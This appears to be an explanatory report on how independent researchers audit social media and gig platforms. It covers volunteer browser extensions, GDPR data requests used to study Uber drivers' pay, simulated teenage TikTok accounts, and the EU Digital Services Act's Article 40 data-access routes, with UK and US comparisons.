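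Volunteers may also differ from other users in ways that affect what they see, and a larger panel doesn't fix that. Most extensions work only in a desktop browser, so they miss what people see in a phone app. They can also copy posts by the volunteer's friends, who have not agreed to take part. The platform can obstruct the research by forbidding such tools in its terms of service, or by changing its page code so that extensions no longer detect ads.

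### Personal-data requests and Uber drivers' pay

People in the EU and the UK can also use Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request a copy of the data a company holds on them, then donate it to researchers. Volunteers supplied the TikTok viewing histories that exposed gaps in the company's research tool. Unlike an extension, a request can produce records from years before the study began and information that never appeared on the user's screen.

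*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such requests to study how Uber pays its drivers in the UK. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests on the drivers' behalf. The researchers combined the files of 258 drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber used to keep a fixed percentage of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing "dynamic" pricing, in which it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers the fares. Around the end of 2024 it started telling them its average cut for the week, but not its cut of each trip.

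Uber maintained that its cut was stable on average. The records supported this, since drivers still received a mean of 75% of the fare. But the median had fallen to 71%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It tended to take a larger percentage of more expensive trips. Two invented trips show how this can cost drivers money without changing the average percentage:

| | Fare | Driver's pay | Driver's share |
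|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | £10 | £9 | 90% |
| Long trip | £40 | £24 | 60% |
| Both trips | £50 | £33 | 66% |

The average of 90% and 60% is still 75%, but the driver would have earned £37.50 instead of £33 under the old fixed rate. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour of driving, after paying drivers but before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024.

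Individual records also let the researchers choose what to count as work. Uber counts the time a driver spends on a trip or on the way to a passenger, while a UK employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for a job. Average pay from 2020 to 2024 was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's. An outsider who received only Uber's hourly average could not have calculated the tribunal's figure from it.

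Of the 114 drivers with data for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The study can't establish that dynamic pricing caused these changes in earnings, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing.

The researchers' claim that pay became less predictable is less convincing. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay worse than guessing the average would, which fits the claim. However, a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in 2023 pay. This suggests the models were unstable, so their failures may be weak evidence of how well drivers can predict their pay.

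The company controls what a request returns. From February 2022, the field that had contained the passenger's fare no longer showed it, and the records of Uber's commission disappeared. The fares came back when dynamic pricing began a year later, but the researchers had to leave out Uber's commission for the year in between. Uber also provided no trip number, so they matched fares to payments by their times.

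The 258 volunteers were a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and those who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble with Uber than other drivers. Collecting the data also took a lot of work. Each request typically returned 40 to 45 disorganised files, and the researchers spent two years working with the organisation and its drivers.

An ad auditor could use the same right to learn what Meta has recorded about a group of volunteers. The right is less useful for finding out who missed a job ad, because a request covers data about the person who makes it, and her file may not record the auctions that the ad lost.

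### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

An auditor who uses test accounts doesn't need volunteers. She creates the accounts, sets their stated age and behaviour, and records everything the platform shows them. Solarova and colleagues used this method to audit TikTok's compliance with the DSA's ban on showing minors ads based on profiling.

In each pair, the simulated teenager was 16 or 17 and the adult 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and an internet connection in Germany. On the first day, software searched for videos on the pair's shared interest, watched them to the end, and liked and saved them. For the next ten days, in December 2025, each pair used TikTok at the same time for an hour a day. A language model read each video's description, and the software then watched and liked the relevant videos and skipped the rest.

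A second model sorted the videos into ordinary posts, ads bought through TikTok, and other promotional posts, such as an influencer's paid endorsement. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's classification about 90% of the time. The accounts saw 1,346 ads and promotional posts in total. This is how many of them matched the account's interest:

| Interest | Bought ads, teenager | Bought ads, adult | Other promotion, teenager | Other promotion, adult |
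|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 2 of 6 | 136 of 148 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness | None shown | 58 of 301 | 40 of 45 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 49 of 208 | 41 of 44 | 82 of 93 |

Some topics are common in everyone's feed, so the researchers compared each account with others of the same age that had different interests. For the teenager interested in fitness, 89% of the other promotional posts were about fitness, compared with 5% for the other two teenagers. The researchers call this difference of 84 percentage points the profiling effect. For the bought ads shown to adults, the effect was only 10 to 16 points.

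TikTok's totals could not have revealed this. Its public library includes an influencer's promotion only if the influencer declares it, and just 14 of the 237 promotional posts shown to the teenagers carried a label. Under the law, these posts aren't ads, because nobody pays TikTok to show them.

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban for the ads it sells. The evidence is thin, since the three teenagers saw only 28 such ads between them. The account interested in gaming even had a profiling effect of 33 points, which was significant under the researchers' test. An exact test, better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The audit does show that the teenagers interested in fitness and gaming saw far fewer bought ads than the matching adults.

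The result for other promotional posts is much stronger, but it may not mean that TikTok selects them for commercial reasons. The accounts liked every fitness video they recognised, so TikTok presumably showed them more fitness videos, some of which were promotions. Comparing the shares of promotions and ordinary posts that matched each interest would show whether TikTok personalised promotions more than the rest of the feed. The distinction may not matter much to a teenager who sees the promotions.

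### Why a test account may not behave like a person

The simulated teenagers had a single interest, liked every video related to it and immediately skipped the rest, whereas a real teenager has several interests, watches some videos out of boredom and likes very few. This probably gave TikTok an unusually clear signal, so the profiling effects may be larger than they would be for most people. The accounts were also new and used a desktop browser, and TikTok could tell their age only from a date of birth. It might infer a real user's age from their behaviour over a longer period.

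Each combination of age and interest also had just one account. The significance tests treat hundreds of videos as independent evidence, although an early recommendation can affect everything the account sees later. The researchers also ran a fourth pair of accounts interested in politics, but the recommendations to both shifted to AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics. The model classified these videos poorly, so the researchers dropped the pair. With ten accounts for each combination, they could have measured how much the results varied between accounts.

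Running more accounts would be expensive because the researchers needed powerful computers to analyse the videos and people to monitor the software continuously. TikTok can ban test accounts, and if it recognises them it could show them something different from what real users see.

Automated accounts may also breach TikTok's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits their use for research on systemic risks, the broad social harms that the law requires platforms to assess. On this reading, the law protects researchers who collect data independently as well as those who request it from the company. Researchers who study other risks or work outside the EU can't rely on that protection.

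### Public data under Article 40

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and their like counts. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need to work at a university, so non-profit organisations can apply too. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. The company must give them access without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible.

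Companies have applied these rules very differently. According to notes on Snurblog, the website of the media researcher Axel Bruns, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. NetLab UFRJ applied to X in October 2025, and X issued a final refusal in December without further explanation. LinkedIn did not approve the laboratory's request either.

The European Commission enforces this duty by looking for a pattern of breaches, which can take years to establish. It does not rule on individual refusals. In July 2024 it first accused X of withholding public data from researchers, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million. It accepted binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress in June 2025 and issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's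 worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). When the Commission reviewed its enforcement in May 2026, X was still the only company it listed as fined.

Public data can help researchers study what people post, but it usually doesn't include who saw a post or ad. Researchers need the second route to find that out.

### How vetted access to internal data works

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. The Dutch regulator ACM gives the examples of online behaviour patterns and information on how algorithms work. The rules for obtaining it come from a delegated act, a supplementary EU law that the Commission adopted in July 2025 and that took effect on 29 October. The process has several stages:

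1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. The second regulator makes the decision in either case. For most of the large platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and has disclosed her funding. She must also show that she can keep the data secure, that she needs this data for this period, and that her research concerns systemic risks in the EU. Finally, she has to promise to publish the results free of charge.
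3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
4. The company provides the data or asks the regulator to change the request. Tech Policy Press puts the maximum time for handling such a change at 30 days, and the company can also ask for mediation.
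5. The researcher analyses the data under conditions set by the regulator.

The company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that commercial concerns can justify a safer form of access but should not automatically lead to a refusal. Mediation doesn't bind the regulator, which still decides whether to change the request.

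Sensitive data is safer in a secure processing environment, where the researcher works on computers run by the company or a third party and the data stays on those computers. The company may restrict which analysis software she uses only if the regulator's conditions allow it.

Unequal delivery of job ads should qualify as a research topic, because the DSA's list of systemic risks includes harm to the right to non-discrimination. An auditor could ask Meta for one row per eligible user for a sample of Dutch job ads, showing the user's gender, whether they were online, their predicted action rate, the bid and whether they saw the ad. She could then check whether women saw fewer ads because of Meta's predictions, higher prices or the time they spent online. No study based on advertisers' reports has been able to fully separate these causes.

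She would have to guess which of these fields Meta keeps. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may request data that they don't list. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a keynote in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial.

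### A refused application and a long wait

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened to one of the first applications, which their team submitted on the day the website opened in October 2025. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they couldn't get through TikTok's research tool, and for internal data on reshares outside the platform, reported content and moderation guidelines.

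The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator found that the team had not adequately justified the data and time periods, shown that they could keep the data secure, or explained their independence from commercial interests and what they would publish. It also did not accept that they belonged to research organisations, although they worked full-time at two Dutch universities, because they had submitted documents in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish.

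Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They treated the application like one for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure that needed help from their universities' lawyers and data protection and security staff. But they also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They defend strict vetting because the data is so sensitive, but warn that it will not end the general shortage of platform data.

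By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Irish law firm Matheson wrote in June that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to request data from a company. Weller said in the 16 September keynote that Bruns describes that no application had succeeded. Searches up to early December found no later report of an approval, or of any company delivering data under Article 40(4).

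After more than ten months, the DSA's strongest access right had apparently produced no datasets. Some of the delay comes from setting up a new procedure, and the first approvals may make later ones faster. But a reasoned request could also bring further delays. Matheson notes that a company can challenge the request in the Irish courts if it believes the researcher isn't entitled to any data.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's duty to share data applies to its search function.

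### The United Kingdom and the United States

British researchers have some of the same tools as their EU colleagues, but no UK law requires platforms to provide them. NetLab UFRJ found that TikTok gives British researchers access to its research API and ad library, and that Meta has extended most of its EU ad library to the UK. Both companies could legally withdraw these tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations on researchers' access, but the Act alone does not oblige platforms to share anything.

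*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that the need for access is growing as governments impose new protections for children, because someone independent has to check whether those protections work. Boutopoulou is on the policy research team of a data access taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK.

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40, so researchers there depend on companies' own programmes or collect the data themselves. Bruns notes that applicants for vetted access in Europe don't have to be based in the EU, so American researchers can apply, but they have to study risks in the EU. They couldn't use this access to audit Meta's US housing ads.

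American lawsuits sometimes produce information for outsiders, as the housing settlement did through Guidehouse's reports. A much larger settlement followed in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to end a lawsuit by 29 state attorneys general. They had accused it of knowingly building addictive and harmful apps. Hutchinson (2026), in *How will Meta’s settlement impact social media?*, lists the main changes for US users under 18:

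- a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m.
- notifications muted by default during school hours
- the option of a feed without algorithmic ranking as the default

None of these terms gives outside researchers any data. The full agreement, which still needed a court's approval, could contain other provisions on monitoring, but neither Hutchinson nor Boutopoulou mentions any right of access for researchers.

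Totals from Meta would be a poor way to judge the time limit. Suppose that out of every 100 teenagers, 60 use the apps for one hour a day, 20 for three hours and 20 for six. The average is 2.4 hours. If the three-hour users accept the limit and drop to two hours, while the six-hour users turn it off, the average falls to 2.2 hours. Meta could accurately report an 8% reduction even though nothing had changed for the heaviest users. Researchers would need to follow the same teenagers before and after the change, or at least see how many spent each amount of time on the apps.

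### Independence and depth

An auditor who wants the company's predictions and bids must accept the company's or a regulator's terms for access, which can change. X ended its free tool for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later. Vetted access has a firmer legal basis, but it covers only the project in the application, and the regulator can end it if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

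A company can also limit access by interpreting "data" narrowly. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, and that platforms tend to take it to mean anonymised, aggregated datasets they have prepared in advance. If regulators accepted this interpretation, a researcher could complete the whole procedure and still receive only aggregated data.

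Companies and researchers also disagree over how precise a request must be. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests without a clear research question. Researchers reply that they can't describe exactly what data they need to find a risk nobody has identified yet. Both concerns are reasonable. A regulator could address them by first approving access to a small sample or a description of the database, then letting the researcher refine the request.

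Secrecy can also make the results harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that researchers with very sensitive data may be unable to share it with peer reviewers, so readers would have to trust both the company's records and the researchers' analysis. The academics in Meta's 2020 election studies faced similar doubts about findings that others couldn't reproduce.

Auditors who collect their own data can choose the question and publish without the company's approval. They can also start quickly, whereas Goanta and Iamnitchi waited almost four months before their request was refused. But their samples are small, and they can observe only what reaches a user's screen or file. They also face more legal risk if the company enforces its terms of service.

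An auditor with vetted access could use volunteers to check the company's records. If 300 people who had installed an extension also agreed to let her find their rows in Meta's data, she could compare the ads Meta recorded for each person with the ads the extension captured. This would reveal missing or altered records of views for those people. Outsiders still could not verify the predictions and bids, because they never appear on anyone's screen.
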